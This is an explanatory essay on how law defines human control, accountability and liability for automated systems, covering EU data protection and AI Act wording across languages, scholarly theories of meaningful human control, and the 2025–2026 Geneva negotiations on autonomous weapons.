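# What "human control", "accountability" and "liability" mean in the law of automated systems

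## The three words, and what a legal definition does

Human control, accountability and liability are legal concepts that link what machines do to people. Human control is a person's power to direct, limit or stop what a machine does. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a regulator who can demand records and then ban a product. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty for a harm or a breach. Laws on weapons, cars, aircraft, medicine, finance and personal data all rely on these concepts, but their meanings differ between fields.

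The word "responsibility" adds to the confusion because it can mean a task, blame, accountability or liability, and speakers often don't say which. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, a commentary on one of its AI principles, describes accountability, responsibility and liability as closely related but different, with meanings that vary across cultures and languages. In practice, accountability and liability can arise separately. An official who has to explain a failed benefits system to a parliamentary committee is accountable to it, but may not owe anyone money. The owner of a dangerous machine may owe damages even if nobody ever asks for an explanation.

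### People, machines and the loop

A human-machine system consists of people and an automated system that share a task, together with the organisation around them. For a face recognition system at the door of an office building, this includes the cameras, the matching software, the guard who looks at the matches, the manager who decided how many matches the guard must clear in an hour, and the company's rules on what happens to a person whom the software flags. In *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, argues for this wide view. He proposes treating people as elements of a system instead of as its users, because lawyers then look at the designers as well as at whoever acted last.

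Engineers, soldiers and lawyers often use the word "loop" to describe a person's role in an automated system. When a human is in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action, so the door stays open until the guard confirms the match. When a human is on the loop, the software locks the door by itself while the guard watches and may step in. When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part while the system runs, although somebody chose the settings beforehand.

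These phrases describe a person's position but not how much that person can do there. A guard in the loop who has two seconds for each match and no second photograph may have less influence than a supervisor on the loop with time to think and a working override. Smith finds the loop phrases "particularly unhelpful" for the related reason that different professions understand them differently. The word "control" may make an engineer think of sensors and actuators correcting each other in real time, a lawyer think of a grant of authority like the one between a principal and an agent, and the public think of runaway cars. When SAE, the standards body for vehicle engineers, defined its levels of driving automation, it avoided the general term "control" and listed what the driver and the driving system each do at each level.

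Smith also distinguishes two senses of "control", which can mean to check something or to commandeer it. A launch code checks the crew of a nuclear missile, since they cannot fire without it, but it does not aim the missile. A person and a machine can both check the same act, each with a veto, but they cannot both commandeer it.

### Five jobs for a control term

Lawmakers have mostly kept the word "control", or close relatives of it such as "oversight" and "intervention". When they define such a term, they attach a legal consequence to it, which a dictionary does not do, and set the term's scope so that the consequence applies where they want it to. There are five kinds of consequence.

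- A control term can decide whether a rule applies at all. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the rule does not apply.
- It can impose a duty. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use.
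- It can attribute an act or a harm to someone. If a state controls a rebel group closely enough, international law treats the rebels' acts as the state's own.
- It can release someone from responsibility. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives immunity from many driving offences to the "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control a self-driving car but is not controlling it.
- It can confer a right. Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles a person to human intervention where a contract or consent is the ground for a solely automated decision.

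Two of these examples come from Article 22 of the GDPR. In the French text that the Council of the EU adopted in 2016, Article 22(1) covers a decision based "exclusivement" (solely) on automated processing, and Article 22(3) grants "une intervention humaine" (human intervention). A bank that involves a clerk in every loan refusal may therefore take those refusals out of Article 22, while a bank that doesn't must provide a clerk on request.

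Nobody can therefore judge a definition of control without knowing what the law uses it for. Suppose a legislature decided that a glance at a screen counts as control. A duty to exercise control would then be easy to fulfil, but a rule attributing harm to whoever had control would be harsh on anyone who had glanced at the screen.

### Control before automation

Judges and legislators gave "control" several technical meanings well before anyone worried about autonomous machines. These meanings differ especially in what a person must control and whether they must exercise that control or merely have it.

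International law has two competing tests for when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, the rebels it financed, trained and equipped. The Court held that such support, even if decisive, was not enough. The United States would have been responsible only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The Court did find that the United States had broken international law through its own acts, including arming and training the contras.

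The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought this test too strict for organised armed groups. In *Tadić* (1999) it required only "overall control", which means that a state must equip or finance the group and also help to plan or coordinate its general military activity, but need not direct each operation. The chamber was deciding whether the war in Bosnia was international, because that determined which rules of war applied to the accused. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test for holding a state responsible for a group's acts, but allowed that it might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international. The two courts may therefore have disagreed partly because they needed the test for different purposes.

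Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, also uses "effective control", but with another meaning. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective command or authority and control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, and if the crimes resulted from that failure to exercise control. Courts test for effective control by asking whether the commander had the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The commander need not have directed the operation, whereas the *Nicaragua* test requires direction by a state.

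Private law also uses control to decide who is liable. In France the person who has custody (*garde*) of a thing is liable for damage that the thing causes, and since the *Franck* judgment of 1941 custody has meant the use, direction and control of it. A thief had stolen Dr Franck's car and killed a postman with it. The Court of Cassation held that Franck no longer had custody because he had lost all three powers. In common-law countries, courts have long asked whether an employer has the right to control how a worker does the job. An employer may have that right without ever giving an instruction. If the employer has it, the worker is more likely to count as an employee, and an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work.

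US securities law takes a similar approach. Congress deliberately left "control" undefined in 1934 because its members doubted that anyone could list the ways of exerting it. The Securities and Exchange Commission later adopted a broad definition that, as Smith notes, depends on having power, whether or not it is exercised.

The "controller" of data protection law is even further from the everyday sense. A controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. The EDPB (2022), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, treats this as a functional concept that serves to allocate responsibilities. A company can be a controller even if another firm runs the computers and the company never sees the data.

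### One law in several languages

The body that the English GDPR calls the "controller" is the "Verantwortlicher", the responsible one, in the German version printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), and the "responsable du traitement" in the French. The English term refers to control and the other two to responsibility, a difference English-speaking lawyers may not notice. EU laws exist in 24 official languages, and a comparison of three of them turns up several such mismatches.

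| Provision | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | human oversight | contrôle humain | menschliche Aufsicht |
| AI Act, Article 16(e), on logs | under their control | sous leur contrôle | ihrer Kontrolle |
| AI Act, Article 26(10) | judicial review | contrôle juridictionnel | justizielle Überprüfung |
| GDPR, public regulator | supervisory authority | autorité de contrôle | Aufsichtsbehörde |
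| GDPR, Article 5(2) | accountability | responsabilité | Rechenschaftspflicht |
| GDPR, heading of Article 24 | responsibility | responsabilité | Verantwortung |
| GDPR, heading of Article 82 | liability | responsabilité | Haftung |

The French text of the AI Act that the Council of the EU adopted in 2024 uses "contrôle" for the supervision of a running system, power over stored logs and the review of a decision by a court. English and German use a different word for each. "Contrôle" often means checking or inspection, as in "autorité de contrôle", the name for a data protection regulator, which inspects companies but does not run them. "Contrôle humain" in Article 14 is therefore probably no stronger than "human oversight". However, "contrôle humain" also translates "human control" in debates on weapons, so a French reader loses the distinction between the two English terms.

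The French word "responsabilité" has an even wider range of meanings. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the principles of data protection and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. *Risiko und Rechenschaftspflicht* (Hansen, 2023), a set of slides from a German data protection authority, shows the English and German versions side by side. The German term, "Rechenschaftspflicht", literally means a duty to render account, so it is close to the English "accountability". The French version uses "responsabilité" here and again in Article 82, on compensation. That article is headed "Droit à réparation et responsabilité" in *Le règlement général sur la protection des données* (2022), the copy of the law published by the French regulator, the CNIL. German has separate words for accountability, liability and responsibility. The heading of Article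 24, in the edition published by the Berlin authority, BlnBDI (2025), uses "Verantwortung", a word for responsibility in general.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010), a paper by Europe's national regulators, proposed writing the principle into EU law. It traces the word to the English-speaking world and warns that most other European languages have no easy equivalent. The regulators feared varying interpretations and a lack of harmonisation. They listed substitutes, including "reinforced responsibility", "assurance" and the French "obligation de rendre des comptes", but chose none of them. They concentrated instead on what a company would have to do, which was to take effective measures and prove on request that it had. The English opinion calls responsibility and accountability two sides of the same coin. The French edition, *Avis n°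 3/2010 sur le principe de la responsabilité* (2010), leaves both nouns in English in that passage because "responsabilité" would have translated both.

In principle, such differences between language versions change little. All the official versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so none prevails as the original. In *CILFIT* (1982), the EU's Court of Justice held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the versions, and that its terms do not necessarily mean what they mean in national law. Where versions diverge, the Court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules. A French court therefore cannot treat "responsabilité" in Article 5(2) of the GDPR as a rule on damages, because Article 82 governs compensation and has its own conditions. French and German developers also have the same duty of human oversight, though the French text of the AI Act calls it "contrôle" and the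 German "Aufsicht". In all three languages, Article 14(4) requires the same abilities for the people in charge of oversight, from understanding a system's limits to pressing a stop button.

The choice of word can still affect what people do before a case reaches a court, since most of them read the law in one language and with the habits of their national law. Even a good translation can leave the law unclear. German has a precise word for accountability, but according to Mertens in *Accountability im europäischen Datenschutzrecht*, it is far from clear which duties the principle places on companies.

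Occasionally the language versions differ in substance. Article 14(5) of the AI Act concerns systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. In English and French, an organisation may not act on the basis of such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The German text that the Council of the EU adopted adds the word "allein" (solely), so the organisation may not act solely on the basis of an unverified identification. If a stadium's system flags a man as a banned fan and a steward also thinks he recognises him, the operator could argue under the German wording that it has two grounds for turning the man away and so does not need verification by two people.

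The argument is probably weak. Article 26(10) of the same Act forbids police decisions based solely on the output of certain identification systems, and its French text includes the word "seule". The drafters would probably have used an equivalent word in the French text of Article 14 if they had meant "solely" there. The purpose of Article 14, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, also favours the stricter reading. But a German operator can make the argument in good faith until the Court of Justice rules on it.

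## How legal scholars define human control

Scholars have proposed several general definitions of human control since the mid-2010s, each to solve a particular problem. One way to compare them is to ask whether the supervisor in the following example is in control of her company's delivery robots. The company runs forty robots on the pavements of a town, and she is its only supervisor. She sits in an office and can stop any robot with a button, though she has never done so, and she can't steer them. Her screen shows the camera pictures from four robots at a time.

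### Stopping and steering

Smith took up the subject because people debating autonomous weapons supported "meaningful human control" but meant different things by it. He distinguishes checking a system, which means having a veto over it, from commandeering it, which means having total authority over it. He places meaningful human control between the two. A soldier must do more to launch a lethal attack than fail to stop it, but need not have total authority over it. The supervisor can check all forty robots but commandeers none. If Smith's standard applied to pavements, she would fall short of it, because she has only ever let the robots proceed.

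The answer changes if being able to control a system counts as controlling it. Under two road traffic treaties, from 1949 and 1968, drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles". When automated driving put this rule in doubt, states amended one of the treaties so that drivers still comply if they can override the automated system or switch it off. A system that meets international vehicle regulations doesn't have to allow either. Smith notes that being able to control something differs from controlling it. If ability is the test, the supervisor controls the whole fleet, and her record is irrelevant.

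He advises using control "as a structure" and not as a standalone term. Regulators, in his view, should describe the goals, inputs, processes and outputs that a system's designer has fixed, and the authority that people or computers have over the rest. The SAE levels of driving automation come close to such a description. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, rejected levels of automation altogether but, like him, treated people as parts of a system. A description of the robots would state that the software chooses their path and speed and that the supervisor may only halt them, without any conclusion about control. This approach is more useful to someone drafting a new rule than to a judge who has to apply an existing one that uses the word "control".

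Smith also worried that a general preference for human control could hinder machines that restrain people, a concern most writers on the subject pass over. Most cars have no speed limiter or alcohol lock, although either could make the roads substantially safer. Suppose a company let a supervisor restart a halted robot, but the software blocked the command whenever a lorry was coming. The block would make the street safer by reducing the supervisor's control.

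### Direct and indirect control

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, thought that debates on weapons and cars had focused too much on the word "autonomy". They asked instead what officials require of people, and compared US defence and transport documents from 2012 to 2018. The two departments had taken opposite positions. A 2012 Defense Department directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its voluntary 2018 guidance, the Department of Transportation no longer assumes that a driver is human or that anyone is on board.

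They derived two types of control from these documents and from the more detailed military rules and state laws below them. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person, who may operate it continuously or only be able to override it, either on site or remotely. Indirect control concerns the grounds for trusting the system's performance. It comes mainly from design, which includes testing and verification that make the machine predictable and reliable, compliance with the law, and equipment such as data recorders. Indirect control also includes control by "ethical code", meaning moral rules that developers set in advance for situations such as an unavoidable crash, but they found that regulators had hardly begun to develop this kind of control.

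One of their examples is close to the delivery robots. California allowed cars with nobody in the driver's seat if the manufacturer linked them to remote operators, who monitor several cars and take over if necessary. The requirements that Firlej and Taeihagh list include a licensed operator, a two-way communication link and monitoring information, but no maximum number of cars. On that model, the supervisor has direct control of all forty robots, assuming the link works.

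Indirect control depends on the company's test results and hardly on her. Her clean record might even support it, if the robots' logs show that she never needed to intervene. But if the company logs only her interventions, her record would look the same had she missed every fault. "Control" is a loose term for this type, since nobody has to do anything while the robots are running. It does cover the engineers who tested the robots, whom we would miss if we looked only for the person with the button.

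Firlej and Taeihagh acknowledge that their study used only public documents, and that classified rules of engagement may tell weapons operators much more about their tasks. They also acknowledge that they studied how officials write rules and not how operators behave. The typology can therefore classify the supervisor's job description but can't settle whether she is able to do the job. Firlej and Taeihagh asked whether a human controls a weapon whose operator has a veto but very little time to use it, and they found no specific official guidance on how an operator should use an override.

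### Tracking and tracing

The best-known theory of meaningful human control comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they observed that the principle had wide support but that engineers could not derive design requirements from it, because nobody had explained in detail what it meant. A human presence was clearly not enough, since someone may press a button by reflex when a light goes on, or may have plenty of influence over a machine without knowing what it can do.

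They started from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, people are responsible for an action if it results from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Take a man with severe agoraphobia who knows that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but can't. His process doesn't respond well enough to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

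- Tracking: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or devices separate a human being from the effects.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards him or her because of those effects and the role he or she occupies.

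Tracking requires that a system have a good record and that it would still respond correctly if the facts were different. This idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Their example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a delivery robot that had learned to stop at zebra crossings, rather than for people, would do well until somebody crossed the road elsewhere.

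The relevant reasons can be those of designers, legislators or others involved rather than the operator. For self-driving cars, the theory gives traffic rules priority over a driver's personal reading of them. The robots could therefore satisfy the tracking condition while the supervisor is asleep, and the company could make the condition easier to meet by keeping the robots off busy streets. Control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is culpable for that reason.

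Tracing is harder to satisfy because one person must have both kinds of understanding. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, and the commanders accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same could happen at the delivery company. Its engineers may know that the cameras miss dark kerbs at dusk but regard safety as the supervisor's job, while she expects to answer for accidents but believes that the cameras miss nothing. The fleet would then be outside meaningful human control, even though every robot has a stop button.

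The theory leaves whoever applies it to decide which moral reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Its proponents accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree on whether a given system meets it. A court would therefore need other standards, such as the highway code. The conditions were partly meant for engineers, who can at least use them as a list of things to find out.

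Even with a theory of control, the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify which human must have control, or over what. With delivery robots, for example, engineers control the software's training data, a manager might assign one supervisor to forty robots, and the town council can ban robots from a street. A pedestrian has to guess whether an approaching robot will stop, because there is no driver to make eye contact with. A law that requires meaningful human control of delivery robots without saying whose control could refer to any of these people. "Meaningful" is also ambiguous, because it could describe the quality of the control or the qualifications of the human.

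### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that lawmakers who worry about an algorithm add a person to the process, often without deciding what the person is for. To survey the resulting laws, the professors define a human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". The person need not be effective, since many of these laws put people in positions where they can't be. The definition also covers people whom others would describe as on the loop, because the ability to intervene in an individual decision is enough. The supervisor therefore qualifies for the robots on her screen. She probably qualifies for the other thirty-six as well, though it is odd to call her "involved" in a turn she knew nothing about.

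Crootof and colleagues call their own definition of a human in the loop misleading because it obscures everyone who designs, trains, buys or inspects the system. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Nobody is in the loop of a modern lift if the task is only to move the cabin, but the passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor. Likewise, a customer who orders a parcel handled by a robot is in the loop if the task includes choosing the destination.

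They therefore recommend that a law specify the role a person is meant to play. They identify nine roles, which can overlap. The last column shows how these roles apply to the supervisor.

| Role | Purpose of having a person | The supervisor of forty robots |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for special circumstances or counter bias | At most for the four robots she is watching |
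| Resilience | To act as a backstop when the machine fails | Only if she learns of the failure in time |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | No, unless she can find out why a robot acted as it did |
| Dignitary | To treat the people affected as persons | Hardly, as they never deal with her |
| Accountability | To have someone who bears liability or blame | Yes, fairly or unfairly |
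| Stand-in | To show that something has been done | Yes |
| Friction | To slow the process down | No, since the robots don't wait for her |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | Yes, one job |
| Interface | To help people deal with the machine | Only if they can call her |

People need different powers depending on their role. Someone there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone there to justify a decision needs to understand it but doesn't need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who takes the blame when a system goes wrong, only has to be present. If the law doesn't specify a role, the company can choose the cheapest one to fill. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to declare the role, apply lighter scrutiny to those that justify their choice well, and fine those that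 refuse to declare one.

An example from Michigan shows why a corrective role also needs a measure of success. The state's unemployment agency used a system that accused people of fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a human had reviewed. The reviewers seem to have helped, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. They still let through many wrong accusations.

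US legislators continue to write such provisions. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026), an overview from the Social Science Research Council, describes human-in-the-loop clauses as a significant new trend in bills for particular sectors. It cites a Washington State law that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. It reports that unions regard these clauses as vital protection against job losses. Preserving medical jobs requires only that a physician hold the post, whereas a physician who is there to catch errors also needs time, the patient's records and the power to overrule the software.

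### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to repair the loop vocabulary. Researchers in different disciplines use "in the loop" both for a worker who labels training examples when the software asks for them and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The two have quite different effects on the outcome, so the proposed definitions are causal:

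- A human is in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. The person is constitutive of the decision, like a gate.
- A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without that person, who can nevertheless intervene to prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself. The person is corrective, like a switch.

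An older scale of automation places a computer that acts only once a person approves just one step below a computer that gives the person a short time to veto its action. Baum and Laux think this small step hides a difference in kind, because at the higher level the computer acts even if the person does nothing.

The supervisor is a switch because the robots keep operating while she is away. She would be a gate if each robot had to wait for her permission before crossing a road. She could also be a gate for crossings and a switch for everything else.

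Baum and Laux also consider a person who watches and deliberately does nothing. Where no sign-off is necessary, such a person makes no causal difference to the particular result, but the watching still matters because they would have stopped a faulty one. This is true of the supervisor for the four robots on her screen but not for the other 36. If one of those had been about to hit a cyclist, she would have been looking at something else. She still counts as on the loop for all forty, because the definition sets a very low bar and requires only that some possible course of events includes her intervention.

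They set a higher standard for a "human overseer", who must be in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI, and must be systematically prepared to do so. They don't specify how much reduction is substantial. A supervisor who switches between cameras might notice a robot that has been stuck on a tram line for ten minutes, but not one that swerves. She may therefore be an overseer for slow faults throughout the fleet, but for sudden faults in at most four robots. Other people can correct the system at other times, such as by reviewing logs every week or by setting speed limits in advance and revising them. These may be the only ways to correct a machine that acts too fast for anyone to stop.

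Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for decision systems already in use. The metaphor comes from engineering diagrams in which information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back to motors, so a person added to the circuit really was in a loop. Software that ranks loan applicants has no such return path. Robots do, and the paper's distinction between a loop that carries information and a loop that carries control is useful for them. The supervisor is in the control loop of forty robots but in the information loop of only four.

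"Humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, means advertising a human in the loop to make a system look safe. To detect it, Wilson and colleagues ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. The company can't point to any interventions by its supervisor. This is some evidence that she has no effect, but the robots may never have needed stopping. The company could test her by staging faults and counting how many she catches in time. She probably won't score high, because people are bad at staying alert for long periods.

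### Changing the facts

The verdicts on the supervisor differ because the definitions depend on different facts, as a few changes to the example make clear.

Suppose the company installs an alarm that rings when a robot is in trouble and shows the robot's camera picture on her screen. If ability is the test, her control doesn't change, because she could already stop every robot. Her position in Firlej and Taeihagh's typology also stays the same. But she could now correct errors throughout the fleet, and if the alarm is reliable and leaves her enough time, she may become an overseer, in Baum and Laux's sense, of all forty robots.

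If the engineers instead tell her about the dark kerbs, the company may satisfy the tracing condition, since she already expects to answer for accidents. She is also better prepared, as an overseer must be, but she still sees only four robots.

If the company dismisses her and removes the stop buttons, there is no longer any direct control or a human on the loop. Indirect control remains because the robots are as well tested as before. They also respond to the same moral reasons, and an engineer who knows their limits and accepts responsibility for them could satisfy the tracing condition. People could therefore still control the fleet under two of the definitions, even though nobody could stop it.

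A legislature that adopts one of these definitions also decides what the company must pay for. The company can satisfy a test of ability with forty stop buttons. To provide an overseer, it needs alarms or more staff, and to satisfy the tracing requirement, it may need only a training course. The cheapest option for the company could be the worst for the supervisor. If the same law attributed accidents to whoever had control, the test of ability would make her answerable for thirty-six robots she could not see.

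## Control over the use of force

Governments have tried for more than a decade to agree on what human control means for weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves. There have been two rival phrases from the start, and most later proposals are based on one or both.

Ashton Carter, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its main clause, which Firlej and Taeihagh compare with transport policy, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause does not mention control, which differs from judgment because a commander can judge an attack lawful hours before launch and have no power over the weapon afterwards.

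The second phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons. The British government had said that weapons would always be under human control, and in April 2013 the group asked what that meant. It called for meaningful control over each attack, and later that year it listed three elements of such control. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

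The American clause is a rule about design, while Article 36's conditions concern the conduct of an attack. Article 36 also made accountability part of control, although one can exist without the other, for example if a commander is held accountable for a weapon that nobody could have stopped.

### The directive since 2023

The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 and kept the clause on human judgement. The Department of Defense's announcement also lists a duty of "appropriate care" for people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Tan (2026) was still arguing for a modest revision in late July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the 3 September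 deadline, so the 2023 text is the safest to cite.

Congress may turn the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill is stricter than the directive's clause in one respect, because it would require the department to make sure that operators exercise judgement, while the clause requires only that weapons allow them to. Smith found the same difference in traffic law between being able to control a vehicle and controlling it.

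The "appropriate" level of judgement depends on the weapon and the mission. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani suggest that a system defending against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (one that circles until it finds a target) used over a city. They read the clause as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary, although the clause uses none of those verbs.

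### The Geneva texts

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, most participating states wanted to require meaningful human control at all times. The United States and others argued that the phrase means different things to different states, making it unsuitable as a binding rule.

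The group looked for another phrase. Its working draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand. For such weapons, the draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, in particular international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. It names three sets of IHL rules:

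- distinction, under which forces may direct attacks only at military targets;
- proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage;
- precautions, which include checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

The draft then lists measures by which states should ensure judgement and control. They include a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, and limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human. States can take almost all of these measures before anyone switches the weapon on. Deactivating the weapon in good time seems to require a person at the controls, but the draft allows a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables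 itself as an alternative.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the new phrase and "meaningful human control" as interchangeable. The organisation was more concerned that the draft called for control without prohibiting weapons that lack it. Belgium saw the phrase as a concession. It told the group's final session (31 August to 4 September 2026) that many delegations had started out from meaningful human control. The record of that debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), is an unofficial automatic transcript. It often renders "LAWS" as "laws" or "loss", so individual words may be wrong.

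The definition excludes some systems that worry critics just as much. Mako and Al-Thani report that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent only about twenty seconds on each person the Lavender system proposed as a target before authorising a strike. Lavender would probably not count as a LAWS because a person approved the strikes, although that person's judgement was often nominal.

### From December to September

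The phrase changed several times in 2026. The Lieber Institute article reports that in March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it had objected the year before to combining judgement and control "in a single package", arguing that a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations. By the summer the draft had dropped "context-appropriate" from the phrase and dealt with context in a separate paragraph. It also stated that human judgement and control did not imply constant direct human control. During the final session the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reversed the order of the nouns.

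| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, updated 2023 | US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| 2013 | Article 36 | "meaningful human control" |
| December 2025 | Geneva working draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| March 2026 | US proposal | "good faith human judgement and care" |
| July 2026 | Draft final report | "human judgement and control" |
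| September 2026 | Adopted report | "control and human judgement" |

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September. Both dates may be right, since the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

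Two more automatic transcripts from the United Nations support the new word order. Turkey used it in a statement for the record a few hours before the adoption. In the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from the following week, the chair describes a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The exact wording of the sentence that explains how people exercise control is unclear from the transcripts. Another United Nations transcript shows that when the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, he moved the discussion of these paragraphs to an informal meeting that evening.

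Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. By its account, the final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also says the text was narrowed from all international law to IHL alone, but the chair's phrase, "applicable in armed conflict", seems wider than that. Norway took the phrase to include human rights law where it applies in war, and Australia took it to include the law of state responsibility.

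### Why the word order mattered

In "human judgement and control", "human" describes both nouns. In "control and human judgement", it describes only "judgement", so the control might be a staff procedure, a software limit or a machine's regulation of itself. This distinction depends on English grammar, and a translation could lose it. In French, the adjective comes last, so a translator could write "contrôle et jugement humains", where the plural ending shows that "humains" describes both nouns.

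Israel supported the change, arguing that the older phrase, presented as a single concept, strongly suggests ongoing human control over a running system. It told the group that, in practice, people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. The UK also supported the change. It saw human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that states apply to their forces and equipment, but held that humans must still make the judgements needed to apply the law.

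Pakistan replied that people take every measure of control. They limit the area and duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the system. It argued that if the text described only the judgement as human, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. The concern was plausible, because Finland, which accepted the chair's text, told the same meeting that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" can abort an attack. But Finland's example also supports the British case, because a weapon that breaks off an attack by itself may spare civilians when no person could act in time.

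Several delegations also cared about whether "judgement" or "control" came first. Pakistan and the African group held that judgement precedes control, because people must first work out what the law requires and then make the weapon conform to it. Sri Lanka feared that putting control first would reduce the human role to administrative oversight. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked only that "human" be linked to both words. Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one, provided the next sentence still described the human role.

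Under the chair's proposal, human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that it will comply with IHL. This sentence caused more disagreement than the choice of nouns. Pakistan objected that a commander could make the determination in good faith and then have nothing more to do, whatever the weapon did next. Israel had the opposite concern, that the sentence might require a human determination for every use. Ireland suggested that people must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

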